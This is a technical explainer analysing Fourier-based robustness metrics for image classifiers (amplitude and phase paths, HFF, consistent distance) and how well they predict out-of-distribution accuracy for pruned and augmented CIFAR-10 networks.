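In this example, each image is a single row of four pixels. The image x₀ = (1, 0, 0, 0) shows an object of brightness 1 in the first position, and x₁ = (0, 2, 0, 0) shows an object twice as bright in the second position. Each image's Fourier transform has four coefficients.

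| Image | Amplitudes | Phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ = (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| x₁ = (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |

Combining the phases of x₀ with the amplitudes of x₁ gives (2, 0, 0, 0), the original object in the same place but brighter. Combining the amplitudes of x₀ with the phases of x₁ gives (0, 1, 0, 0), the original object moved one pixel to the right.

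The example shows why changing amplitude seems safer than changing phase. It also shows that changing phase need not destroy an image's meaning, because a cat that has moved one pixel to the right is still a cat. Real phase paths are more destructive because they shift the phases of different waves by unrelated amounts, which breaks up edges.

The intermediate images also differ by type of path. Halfway along the amplitude path, the row is (1.5, 0, 0, 0), a slightly brighter object. Halfway along the pixel path, it is (0.5, 1, 0, 0), the double exposure that makes pixel paths hard to interpret. Halfway along the phase path, it is about (0.60, 0.60, −0.10, −0.10), so the object has spread over two pixels and slightly darkened the other two. The third Fourier coefficient of a four-pixel row is always real, so its phase is 0° or 180°. Halfway between them, the formula gives a phase of 90°, which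 is impossible for an image with real pixel values, so the calculation here discards the imaginary part of the result.

If the path mixes only the low frequencies, the third coefficient, the highest frequency in the row, keeps its phase from x₀ while the others take theirs from x₁. The path then ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which shows neither the original object nor a moved one. A phase path with a cutoff can therefore end at an image with no obvious correct label, because its coarse layout comes from one photograph and its fine detail from another.

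### Phases are angles

The mixing formula treats phases as ordinary numbers, but a phase is an angle, so 180° and −180° are the same phase. Chen and colleagues compute phases with the arctangent function, and software usually returns them between −180° and 180°. Phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but a straight line between the two numbers covers 340° and passes through 0° at its midpoint, almost the opposite of the phase at both ends. The wave's light and dark stripes therefore nearly change places in the middle of the path, although they start and finish in almost the same position.

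If the phases of the two images are unrelated and spread evenly over the circle, a quarter of the waves change phase along the longer arc. The average phase change is then 120°, compared with 90° if every wave took the shorter arc. Which waves take the longer arc depends on the range of angles the software returns. If that range is 0° to 360°, the path from 170° to 190° follows the shorter arc, but the path from 10° to 350° follows the longer one.

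Interpolating phase can also distort colour images if the transform treats each colour channel separately, as is usual. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph tend to look alike, so their phases are often close. For example, a wave might have a phase of 179° in the red channel and −179° in the green one, which are 2° apart. If both phases move to 0°, then halfway there they will be at 89.5° and −89.5°. Because these are nearly opposite, the image will contain coloured stripes that neither photograph has.

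Rotating each phase through the smaller of the two possible angles would avoid both problems. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe phase mixing only as analogous to amplitude mixing and mention no such correction. The correction would leave amplitude paths and the endpoints of phase paths unchanged, but it would change the intermediate images on which both phase metrics depend.

### Consistent distance

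Consistent distance (CD) is the index of the first image on a path that the classifier labels differently from the original image. For example, if the classifier labels every image through image 59 "cat" and image 60 "dog", the CD is 60. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that CD always lies between 1 and 100 and is often at least 40. This range is consistent with numbering the original image 0 and assigning a CD of 100 to paths on which the label never changes.

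CD was introduced as a more intuitive measure of the robustness that HFF measures, but the two can disagree sharply. The table below gives both scores for a two-class classifier on a path of 100 images, using the HFF conventions from the earlier worked example.

| Probability of the original class along the path | CD | HFF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1 throughout | 100 | 0 |
| Switches from 1 to 0 at image 10 | 10 | 0.35 |
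| Switches from 1 to 0 at image 90 | 90 | 0.35 |
| Switches from 0.55 to 0.45 at image 50 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Drops from 1 to 0.55 at image 50 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Is 0 at image 20 and 1 everywhere else | 20 | 0.45 |

A switch at image 10 has the same HFF as a switch at image 90, although in the second case the classifier's prediction stayed the same through nine times as much change. HFF uses only the magnitudes of the prediction curve's Fourier transform, not the phases, which depend on where along the path the prediction switches.

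CD records where the label changes but does not measure confidence. If confidence falls from 1 to 0.55 and the label stays the same, CD stays at its maximum, while HFF rises to 0.19. CD is therefore also unaffected by rescaling the raw scores, which can lower HFF.

CD depends entirely on the first change of label. A classifier that changes its label only for the image at position 20 gets the same CD as one that changes its label there and never returns to the original. CD also treats a change from one breed of terrier to another the same as a change from a terrier to a truck. ImageNet has many closely related classes, so the label may change early on a path even if the classifier's predictions stay within the same broad category.

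Neither metric uses the correct label. A network that labels every image "cat" would get the best possible CD and HFF, so the metrics can only be informative among networks that already classify ordinary images reasonably well.

### What a good phase score would be

On amplitude paths, the subject usually stays recognisable to the end, so a good classifier should keep its label and have a high CD and a low HFF. The right behaviour on phase paths is less clear, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues changed their account of it between the first and published versions of their paper.

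In the first version, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues state that phase paths destroy meaning. If so, a classifier that keeps its label to the end of a phase path is relying on something other than the subject, such as the texture that the unchanged amplitudes preserve. More accurate classifiers should then change their labels sooner and have a lower phase CD. Their phase HFF might also be higher, as it is for accurate models on pixel paths between different classes. Consistent with this view, they attribute the robustness of CLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with captions, to low sensitivity to amplitude alone. But in the same version they also expect better models to have lower HFF and higher CD on both amplitude and phase paths, which contradicts this view.

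In the published version, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite Wichmann and colleagues' experiment and note that human vision tolerates both amplitude and phase damage to some extent. They say that phase paths destroy meaning "more rapidly" than amplitude paths, and they attribute CLIP's robustness to low sensitivity to both amplitude and phase. On this view, a good classifier should keep its label under phase damage as people do, which means a higher phase CD and a lower phase HFF. They still write in the methods section that changing the phase can "reliably destroy" an image's meaning.

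The human results suggest that both accounts are partly right, each for a different stretch of the path. If a phase path covers all frequencies, the phases of the two images are unrelated, and each phase takes the shorter way round, then after a fraction λ of the path every phase has shifted by a random angle between −180λ and +180λ degrees. This is the noise that Wichmann and colleagues used. Their subjects hardly made a mistake at ±90°, which is halfway along the path, and were still right more than 75% of the time at ±120°, two thirds of the way along.

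Straight-line mixing damages the image sooner. The expected correlation between a damaged image and the original is the average cosine of the phase shifts, which is 0.64 for noise of ±90° and 0.41 for ±120°. With straight-line mixing, the correlation falls to 0.41 by halfway along the path.

A classifier that behaved like a person would therefore keep its label for roughly the first half of such a path and then often change it, so its phase CD would be well above 1 but below 100. This estimate is rough. The actual paths leave the high-frequency phases unchanged, which should help people recognise the original for longer, but spotting an animal is easier than choosing among 1,000 labels. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did not ask people to label the images on their paths, so the point at which a good classifier should change its answer is unknown.

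Their ImageNet results are also inconclusive. They fitted lines relating each metric to accuracy on eight shifted test sets. Among 33 CLIP models, lower phase HFF and higher phase CD went with higher accuracy on all eight, as one would expect if good classifiers tolerate phase damage. Among 33 other networks, higher accuracy on all eight went with higher phase CD, which indicates less sensitivity to phase, but also with higher phase HFF, which indicates more.

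Differences in confidence could explain the contradiction. A confident change of label raises HFF more than a less confident one, even if it happens later on the path. If the more accurate standard networks are also more confident, they could score higher on both metrics without being more sensitive to phase. Researchers could test this by rescaling each network's logits so that all networks have the same average confidence, then recomputing HFF. The rescaling would not change CD.

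## Scoring the metrics: pruned CIFAR-10 networks and the failure on noise

On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the metrics on pruned networks. Pruning deletes a large share of a network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Depending on the method, it can raise or lower OOD accuracy while leaving ID accuracy almost unchanged, so ID accuracy cannot predict the difference. The metrics predicted OOD accuracy well under shifts such as a change in brightness but poorly under noise, where several of them had the opposite relationship to accuracy from the one expected.

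### Eight predictors, one at a time

The study compares eight predictors, all measured on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

- ID accuracy
- the Jacobian norm
- HFF on within-class pixel paths
- HFF on between-class pixel paths
- HFF and CD on amplitude paths
- HFF and CD on phase paths

The Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of the network changes with each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 network it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large norm means that a tiny change to the image can change the outputs a lot. A small norm can push the boundary between two classes away from the training images, so a random disturbance is less likely to move an image across it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues estimated the norm by combining the outputs into a single number with random coefficients, computing how fast that number changes with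 the pixels, and averaging over 10 sets of coefficients and 400 images. The CIFAR-10 networks had norms between 2 and 50. The Jacobian norm describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, while HFF and CD follow the predictions along a whole path.

For each shift and each of three architectures, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts OOD accuracy from a single predictor. The architectures were Conv8, VGG16 and ResNet-18, which unlike the other two has shortcuts that carry the signal past some layers. The networks used to fit each line share an architecture and a family of pruning methods, but differ in the exact method and in the share of weights deleted (50, 60, 80, 90 or 95%). The published slopes and R² values are averages over the three architectures.

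On brightness, for example, the slope for amplitude HFF was −6.73 among conventionally pruned networks. If OOD accuracy is on the probit scale in these fits, as it is in the fits against ID accuracy, then an HFF 0.01 higher corresponds to an accuracy about 0.067 lower on that scale, or about one percentage point near 92% accuracy.

The R² values need a baseline too, because each line is fitted to few networks. If each combination of method and pruning level contributes one network, the design gives about 20 networks per architecture for two of the pruning families and 10 for the third. Two unrelated quantities have an average R² of about 0.05 when measured on 20 networks and about 0.11 on 10, so values in that range are not evidence of a relationship.

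### Three families of pruning

The pruning methods come from *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It sorts six methods into three families.

**Traditional pruning** deletes the smallest weights and lets the rest adjust. Fine-tuning trains the network fully, deletes the chosen share of weights all at once, and then trains a little longer to recover the lost accuracy. Gradual magnitude pruning deletes weights in small steps during training.

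**Rewinding** prunes the network over many rounds. In each round, the researchers train the network fully and delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights. Weight rewinding then returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training, while learning-rate rewinding keeps their trained values and restarts only the schedule of training step sizes. Thirteen rounds remove about 95% of the weights.

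**Pruning at initialisation** starts from a network with random weights and uses the training images only to choose which weights to delete, never to train them. Edge-popup is one such method. Another, biprop, also reduces every remaining weight to one of two values. A ResNet-18 pruned in this way reached about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.1% for the ordinary trained network.

In 2021, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to overturn the view that pruning harms robustness. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that gradual magnitude pruning reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by as much as 40%. The 2021 study confirmed the harm for traditional pruning, but found that rewinding brought moderate gains on CIFAR-10-C and that pruning at initialisation often brought larger ones. For rewinding, the number of rounds seemed to matter most. In a ResNet-18 with 95% of its weights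 removed, fine-tuning with a longer recovery period reached 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, adding one round of learning-rate rewinding reached 72.6%, and every version with four or more rounds reached at least 75%.

### Sorting shifts by frequency

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used the power spectral density (PSD), which measures how much energy an image has at each frequency, to sort the shifts. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they subtracted the original test image from its corrupted version, computed the PSD of the difference, and averaged over all images.

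Simple cases show why this separates the corruptions. Adding the same amount of light to every pixel gives a uniform grey difference image, which has energy only at frequency zero. Reducing contrast pulls each pixel towards the average, so the difference image is a faint negative of the photograph and, like the photograph, has most of its energy at low frequencies. The difference image for Gaussian noise is the noise itself, which spreads its energy evenly over all the waves. Most of the waves in a 32 by 32 image have high frequencies, so most of the noise energy is at high frequencies.

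| Band | Shifts from CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Brightness and contrast changes; snow, frost and fog; the re-collected images of CIFAR-10.1 |
| Mid | Four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom); pixelation; JPEG compression; elastic distortion |
| High | Three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) |

CIFAR-10.1 required a different calculation because its images are new photographs, with no originals to subtract. The researchers computed the average PSD of each class in both test sets, took the difference, and averaged over the ten classes. This calculation ignores phase, so two sets of photographs with the same average amplitudes would appear identical even if they depicted different things. The label "low-frequency" is therefore a weaker claim for CIFAR-10.1 than for brightness or contrast.

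### Where the metrics work

The table gives the R² of each predictor for traditionally pruned networks. The first three shifts are low-frequency, the next two are mid-frequency and the last two are high-frequency.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10.1 | Brightness | Contrast | Defocus blur | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID accuracy | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
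| Jacobian norm | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pixel HFF, within-class | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Pixel HFF, between-class | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Amplitude HFF | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Amplitude CD | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Phase HFF | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
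| Phase CD | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

On the low-frequency shifts, within-class pixel HFF and the two amplitude metrics account for most of the variation in OOD accuracy. As expected, smoother networks and networks that keep their label for longer are more accurate. But ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy better on all three shifts and is much easier to measure, so the metrics aren't needed on the shifts where they work well.

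Among networks pruned at initialisation, the amplitude metrics were even stronger on low-frequency shifts. On brightness, R² was 0.88 for HFF and 0.84 for CD, against 0.97 for ID accuracy. The metrics were weaker in the rewinding family, where amplitude HFF reached only 0.53 on brightness and 0.31 on CIFAR-10.1, and the R² for ID accuracy also fell to 0.59 on CIFAR-10.1. Rewound networks probably differ too little for a strong correlation. In the 2021 study, the ID accuracies of six rewound ResNet-18s ranged only from 94.9% to 95.7%. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so the sampling error of a single network's accuracy is about 0.7 points at 90%, almost as large as that range. Some of this error cancels because all the networks are tested on the same images.

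The Jacobian norm did poorly almost everywhere, succeeding only with rewound networks on mid-frequency shifts. On pixelation its R² was 0.75, the highest of the eight, and a lower norm went with higher accuracy, as expected.

The phase metrics were weak predictors on the low-frequency shifts in all three families, scoring no higher than 0.42. One reason to expect this, given in the previous section, is that it is unclear how a good classifier should respond to phase damage.

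### Where they fail

The fits get steadily worse as the shift moves to higher frequencies. For traditionally pruned networks on Gaussian noise, R² was 0.16 for ID accuracy, 0.24 for within-class pixel HFF and 0.09 for amplitude HFF. On impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, no predictor exceeded 0.10. Rewound networks did no better on Gaussian noise. Phase HFF was the best of the eight predictors at 0.25, and ID accuracy scored 0.10, about what chance would give. This is consistent with the weak correlation that Miller and colleagues found for Gaussian noise across a much wider collection of models.

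The Jacobian norm is the most disappointing predictor here, with an R² of 0.05, because it is meant to measure resistance to random disturbances such as Gaussian noise. It probably fails because the Jacobian describes the effect of vanishingly small changes, while the noise in CIFAR-10-C is strong enough to roughly halve an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy.

Networks pruned at initialisation had higher R² values on noise, but the relationships had the wrong signs. The next table compares this family on brightness and Gaussian noise.

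| Predictor | Brightness: slope | Brightness: R² | Gaussian noise: slope | Gaussian noise: R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID accuracy | +0.97 | 0.97 | −1.16 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Pixel HFF, within-class | −8.09 | 0.85 | +10.65 | 0.38 |
| Pixel HFF, between-class | +9.32 | 0.57 | −10.94 | 0.31 |
| Amplitude HFF | −5.90 | 0.88 | +7.09 | 0.47 |
| Amplitude CD | +0.05 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.47 |
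| Phase HFF | −6.66 | 0.35 | +16.98 | 0.49 |
| Phase CD | +0.02 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.42 |

On noisy images, the slope changes sign for every predictor except the Jacobian norm, whose slopes round to zero. In this family, networks that are less smooth along amplitude paths and change their labels sooner are more accurate on noisy images. Noise accuracy also falls as ID accuracy rises. At a slope of −1.16, a rise in ID accuracy from 93% to 94% goes with a fall in noise accuracy from 55% to about 51%. Anyone using these metrics to choose a network for noisy images would have picked one of the worse ones.

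Diffenderfer and colleagues published accuracies that allow a rough check for ResNet-18. They list twelve ResNet-18 networks pruned at initialisation without data augmentation, with 80, 90 or 95% of the weights removed. ID accuracy ranges from 92.1% to 94.4%, and accuracy on Gaussian noise from 49.3% to 64.4%. ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with brightness accuracy but about −0.4 with noise accuracy. Each additional point of ID accuracy goes with about three points less on noise. This trend is weak, and more than half of it comes from one network, which has the lowest ID accuracy and the second-highest noise accuracy.

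The reversal also extends beyond noise. For networks pruned at initialisation, ID accuracy had a negative slope on two of the mid-frequency shifts with a clear trend, pixelation (−0.31) and glass blur (−0.85). Phase HFF was the best predictor on both, with an R² of about 0.6, but networks with higher scores were again more accurate.

### What pruning at initialisation gains

The heat maps in the 2021 study show which frequencies each pruning family helps with. The researchers added single waves to the test images, as in the Fourier heat map described earlier, at three strengths (norms of 3, 4 and 6), and subtracted the ordinary network's error rates from those of each pruned network. For Conv8 with 80% of the weights removed, pruning at initialisation lowered the error rate at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points in places. Rewinding gave mild to moderate improvements over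 much of the spectrum. Traditional pruning increased sensitivity to more of the waves than either of the other families did, and raised the error rate by 10 points in some cases.

The table compares the CIFAR-10-C results of an ordinary ResNet-18 with those of two versions that have about 80% of the weights removed, all trained or pruned without data augmentation. Entries are accuracies in per cent.

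| Test images | Ordinary network | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| Brightness | 93.5 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| Contrast | 78.2 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| Defocus blur | 81.8 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Motion blur | 78.1 | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.5 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| Shot noise | 59.1 | 61.0 | 71.6 |
| Impulse noise | 54.0 | 55.7 | 64.4 |

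Edge-popup lost a little accuracy on the original images and on low-frequency shifts, but gained 10 to 18 points on noise. Rewinding gained a little everywhere, and most on blur. The researchers found that networks pruned at initialisation but with ordinary weights could also be more robust than the unpruned network, so the gain from edge-popup does not depend on two-valued weights.

A later study suggests that sparse networks resist noise even when their weights are trained. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that start sparse and repeatedly delete some connections and grow others during training. A ResNet-34 with half its weights missing beat the full network on 18 of 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50s with 10% of their weights missing showed their clearest gains on impulse,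 Gaussian and shot noise. For the strongest impulse and Gaussian noise, one method's accuracy was nearly 25% higher, in relative terms, than the full network's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse training, which they say makes networks attend less to high frequencies. Their networks were much less sparse than most of the pruned CIFAR-10 ones, so the two sets of gains may have different causes.

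### Why the metrics miss noise

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not explain the failure, so any explanation is an inference from the design of the metrics and the published numbers.

One possible reason the metrics fail on noise is that the paths cover too few frequencies. On CIFAR-10, amplitude and phase paths alter only the lowest 40% of frequencies, which is 169 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so about 83% of it falls on coefficients that these paths don't alter. A network could be completely stable along the paths and still fail badly when the fine detail becomes noisy.

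The paths' poor coverage of the noise band cannot fully explain the failure, because the same paths predict noise accuracy well for networks trained on noisy images, as the next section describes. Pixel paths, which mix all frequencies, also fail on noise, but this is weaker evidence because the difference between two photographs is mostly low-frequency. A direct test would repeat the regressions with amplitude paths that alter only the highest 60% of frequencies. If coverage is the problem, those paths should predict noise accuracy for ordinary networks.

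A second likely cause is that a network can be insensitive without being correct. Neither HFF nor CD uses the correct label, and neither shows which features a prediction depends on. Suppose one network recognises a cat by its outline and another by the texture of its fur. Both networks' predictions may stay the same when the strength of the low-frequency waves changes, but it takes much less noise to obscure the fur than the outline. In Miller and colleagues' toy calculation, noise similarly obscures the features used by a classifier that relies on directions in which images hardly vary.

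This could also account for the reversed slopes. Among networks pruned at initialisation, one that uses more fine detail would be more accurate on clean images, where fine detail is informative, and less accurate on noisy ones than one that relies on coarse structure. The latter might also have a higher amplitude HFF, because its predictions depend on exactly the waves that the path alters. Wu and colleagues' proposal that sparse networks rely less on high frequencies fits this account, but nobody has measured which features the pruned CIFAR-10 networks use.

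Averaging over architectures may also hide slopes of opposite sign. For rewound networks on impulse noise, the published average slope for ID accuracy is −0.17, with an average R² of 0.50. But the 2021 accuracies for six rewound ResNet-18s lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about +1.3 on the probit scale. If those six are representative of the ResNet-18s in the later study, the slopes for Conv8 and VGG16 must average about −0.9 to bring the mean down to −0.17. A user would then need to know the sign for their own architecture before using the metric, and learning it requires the labelled noisy images that the metric is supposed to replace.

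Fitting a separate line for each architecture also leaves out differences between architectures. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that Conv8 and VGG16 had higher effective robustness than ResNet-18 on several mid- and high-frequency corruptions when trained without augmentation. Even on low-frequency shifts, the architectures sometimes shared one line and sometimes fell on different ones. A regression within one architecture cannot show whether a metric predicts these gaps, although people often want a prediction to help them choose between architectures.

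### Do the metrics add anything to ID accuracy?

Each regression uses a single predictor, so even a good fit doesn't show that a metric adds information beyond ID accuracy. A metric that merely tracks ID accuracy will predict OOD accuracy wherever ID accuracy does. A useful metric can also look useless on its own. On brightness, ID accuracy leaves 4% of the variation among traditionally pruned networks unexplained. A metric that was uncorrelated with ID accuracy but explained exactly that 4% would have an R² of only 0.04, yet the two together would predict brightness accuracy perfectly.

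A high R² therefore does not by itself show that a metric predicts OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does. For traditionally pruned networks, within-class pixel HFF has a higher R² than ID accuracy on 11 of the 16 shifts, but by at most 0.08. Amplitude HFF has a higher R² on only two, impulse noise and glass blur, and by at most 0.03. The best scores are also weak evidence on their own, because eight predictors, 16 shifts and three pruning families give 384 R² values, and some predictor must come first in each group.

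The published slopes allow a rough check of whether HFF is redundant with ID accuracy. If amplitude HFF contains no information about OOD accuracy beyond what it reveals about ID accuracy, its slope on every shift should be the ID accuracy slope times the same constant, the change in ID accuracy per unit of HFF. For networks pruned at initialisation, brightness accuracy closely tracks ID accuracy (R² = 0.97), so we can use it to estimate the constant as −5.90 / 0.97 ≈ −6.1. The same calculation for phase HFF gives −6.9. The table compares the slopes predicted from these constants with the published ones.

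| Shift | Amplitude HFF: slope if redundant | Amplitude HFF: published slope | Phase HFF: slope if redundant | Phase HFF: published slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −4.8 | −4.7 | −5.4 | −6.8 |
| Contrast | −5.3 | −5.5 | −6.0 | −7.2 |
| Defocus blur | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 | +1.1 |
| Pixelation | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +11.2 |
| Gaussian noise | +7.1 | +7.1 | +8.0 | +17.0 |
| Impulse noise | +3.5 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +8.6 |

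For amplitude HFF the agreement is very close, even on noise, where the slope has the opposite sign. In this family, amplitude HFF seems to measure little beyond ID accuracy, and it takes more computation. Its reversal on noise would then follow from the reversal of ID accuracy. This also weakens the idea that coarse-structure networks have a higher HFF because of the waves they rely on.

Phase HFF, however, may contain information that ID accuracy lacks, since its slopes on pixelation and noise are far more positive than redundancy would predict. On pixelation its R² was 0.61, against 0.33 for ID accuracy. If so, networks that are more easily disturbed by changes to low-frequency phases do better, the opposite of what the metric's designers expected. Those phases encode coarse layout, so sensitivity to them could be a sign that a network uses the layout, which survives both noise and pixelation.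 This explanation is speculative. The constant for phase HFF comes from a poor fit (R² = 0.35 on brightness), and all the slopes are averages over three architectures that may disagree.

A proper test would work on individual networks.

1. For each shift, predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy alone.
2. Add one Fourier metric to the regression and see how much the prediction improves. Equivalently, check whether the metric predicts effective robustness.
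3. Judge the improvement on networks that played no part in the fit, for example by leaving out one architecture or one pruning method at a time. An extra predictor always raises R² on the networks used for fitting, and with 10 to 20 networks per line the rise can be large by chance.
4. Choose the metric on some shifts and test it on others, so that the best of eight does not win by luck.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues publicly released the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks, the metric values and their code as RobustNets, so the regressions would need no new training. They describe their experiments as correlational and invite others to use the collection to look for causes. No published study appears to have run the combined regression on these networks, and it would be the easiest way to find out whether phase HFF predicts anything that ID accuracy does not.

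## Matching the frequency content of training and test data

Several metrics that failed on noisy images in the previous section worked well once Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained the networks on noisy images. They attribute this to the spectral match, the similarity between the frequency content of the training images, after any augmentation, and that of the test images. They claim that a closer match leads to higher OOD accuracy and makes that accuracy easier to predict from ID accuracy, within-class pixel HFF and the two amplitude metrics.

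Both claims hold for most corruptions of CIFAR-10. But the prediction claim probably holds because a shift that closely matches the training data is hardly a shift any more, so ID accuracy is enough to predict how networks will do on it. That would make the Fourier metrics less useful.

### Noise training and its side effects

The accuracy claim builds on *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, which compared differently trained copies of a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. One had ordinary training, another had Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, and a third had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly in whatever way most misleads the network. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

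| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

Both methods greatly improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on fog and contrast, which are low-frequency corruptions. The researchers concluded that both methods make a network rely more on low-frequency information, which noise mostly leaves intact and fog disturbs. To check this, they put a filter that removes fine detail in front of an ordinary network. The network's accuracy rose to 74.5% on shot noise and fell to 81.9% on fog.

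*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports the same change in a different task, identifying the program that generated an image. A network trained on clean images used mainly high frequencies, while one trained on corrupted images had the reverse profile. The change was only partial, since removing the top tenth of the spectrum still lowered the second network's accuracy by 14.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the bottom tenth.

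These results fit the accuracy claim, but the 2019 researchers also ran a direct test whose result contradicts it. They built "fog noise", a sum of random waves whose average strength at each frequency equals that of the fog corruption, and trained a network on images with this noise added. The network did worse on fog than the ordinary network at every severity, so matching the spectrum was not enough to improve accuracy on fog. Accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the densest.

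One suggested reason is that low and high frequencies are not symmetrical. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse structure. Another likely reason is that a power spectrum leaves out phase. Fog noise has the same power spectrum as fog but random phases, so it doesn't look like fog.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that begins with low-frequency image content. The resulting models were more robust than the baseline to brightness, contrast, fog and frost. Noise training also makes fine detail less useful to the network, but it reduces robustness to fog. The frequency content of the training images alone therefore does not determine which corruptions a network will resist.

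### A distance between spectra

Diffenderfer and colleagues quantified the match between the frequency content of training and test data so that they could choose between networks at test time. In each of their ensembles, half the networks were trained on noisy images and half on AugMix images. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations to a training image, such as shifting it or changing its colours, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different answers to differently altered copies of the same image. It leaves out operations that duplicate the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

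They compute the distance between an augmentation and a batch of test images as follows.

1. Apply the augmentation to a sample of 5,000 training images.
2. Compute the power (squared amplitude) of every wave in each image, and average it over all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction. This gives a short list of numbers per image, running from low to high frequency.
3. Replace each number with its reciprocal, then divide the list by its norm so that its length is 1.
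4. Do the same for a batch of 100 test images and average the 100 lists.
5. Find the augmented training image whose list is nearest to that average. The Euclidean distance between the two is the distance between the augmentation and the batch.

Using the nearest image instead of the average one means that an augmentation counts as close to a corruption even if it only occasionally produces similar images.

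Taking the reciprocal makes the high frequencies dominate the list, because natural images have the least power there. The researchers chose it because the augmentations differed most clearly at high frequencies. The example below shows the effect with three frequency bands. The distances are from an ordinary image with power 100, 10 and 1 in the low, middle and high bands.

| Change to the image | Power in the three bands | Distance with the reciprocal | Distance without it |
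| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise adds 5 to every band | 105, 15, 6 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| Blur weakens the upper bands | 100, 5, 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Extra power in the low band only | 150, 10, 1 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Contrast halved | 25, 2.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The reciprocal makes the distance much more sensitive to noise and almost insensitive to low-frequency changes. Halving the contrast divides the power in every band by four, but step 3 cancels this. The measure therefore mainly detects unusual amounts of fine detail and is poorly suited to judging whether training data match fog or a change of brightness.

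### How often the distance picked the best network

For each batch of test images, a selector computes the distance to both augmentations and uses only the networks trained with the nearer one to classify the batch. The table gives the percentage of images that the selector sent to the noise-trained networks and the percentage accuracy of an unpruned ResNet-18 after each kind of training.

| Test images | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise | Sent to noise-trained networks |
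| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 93.9 | – |
| Brightness | 93.5 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 78.2 | 91.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| Fog | 88.2 | 92.2 | 81.9 | 0 |
| Snow | 82.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 0 |
| Frost | 78.2 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 61.4 |
| Defocus blur | 81.8 | 94.3 | 85.8 | 11 |
| Motion blur | 78.1 | 92.4 | 80.9 | 0 |
| Zoom blur | 76.4 | 93.2 | 84.9 | 3.8 |
| Glass blur | 55.1 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 100 |
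| Pixelation | 76.1 | 88.7 | 88.1 | 0.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.0 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 1.8 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.5 | 81.7 | 91.3 | 100 |
| Shot noise | 59.1 | 85.9 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 100 |

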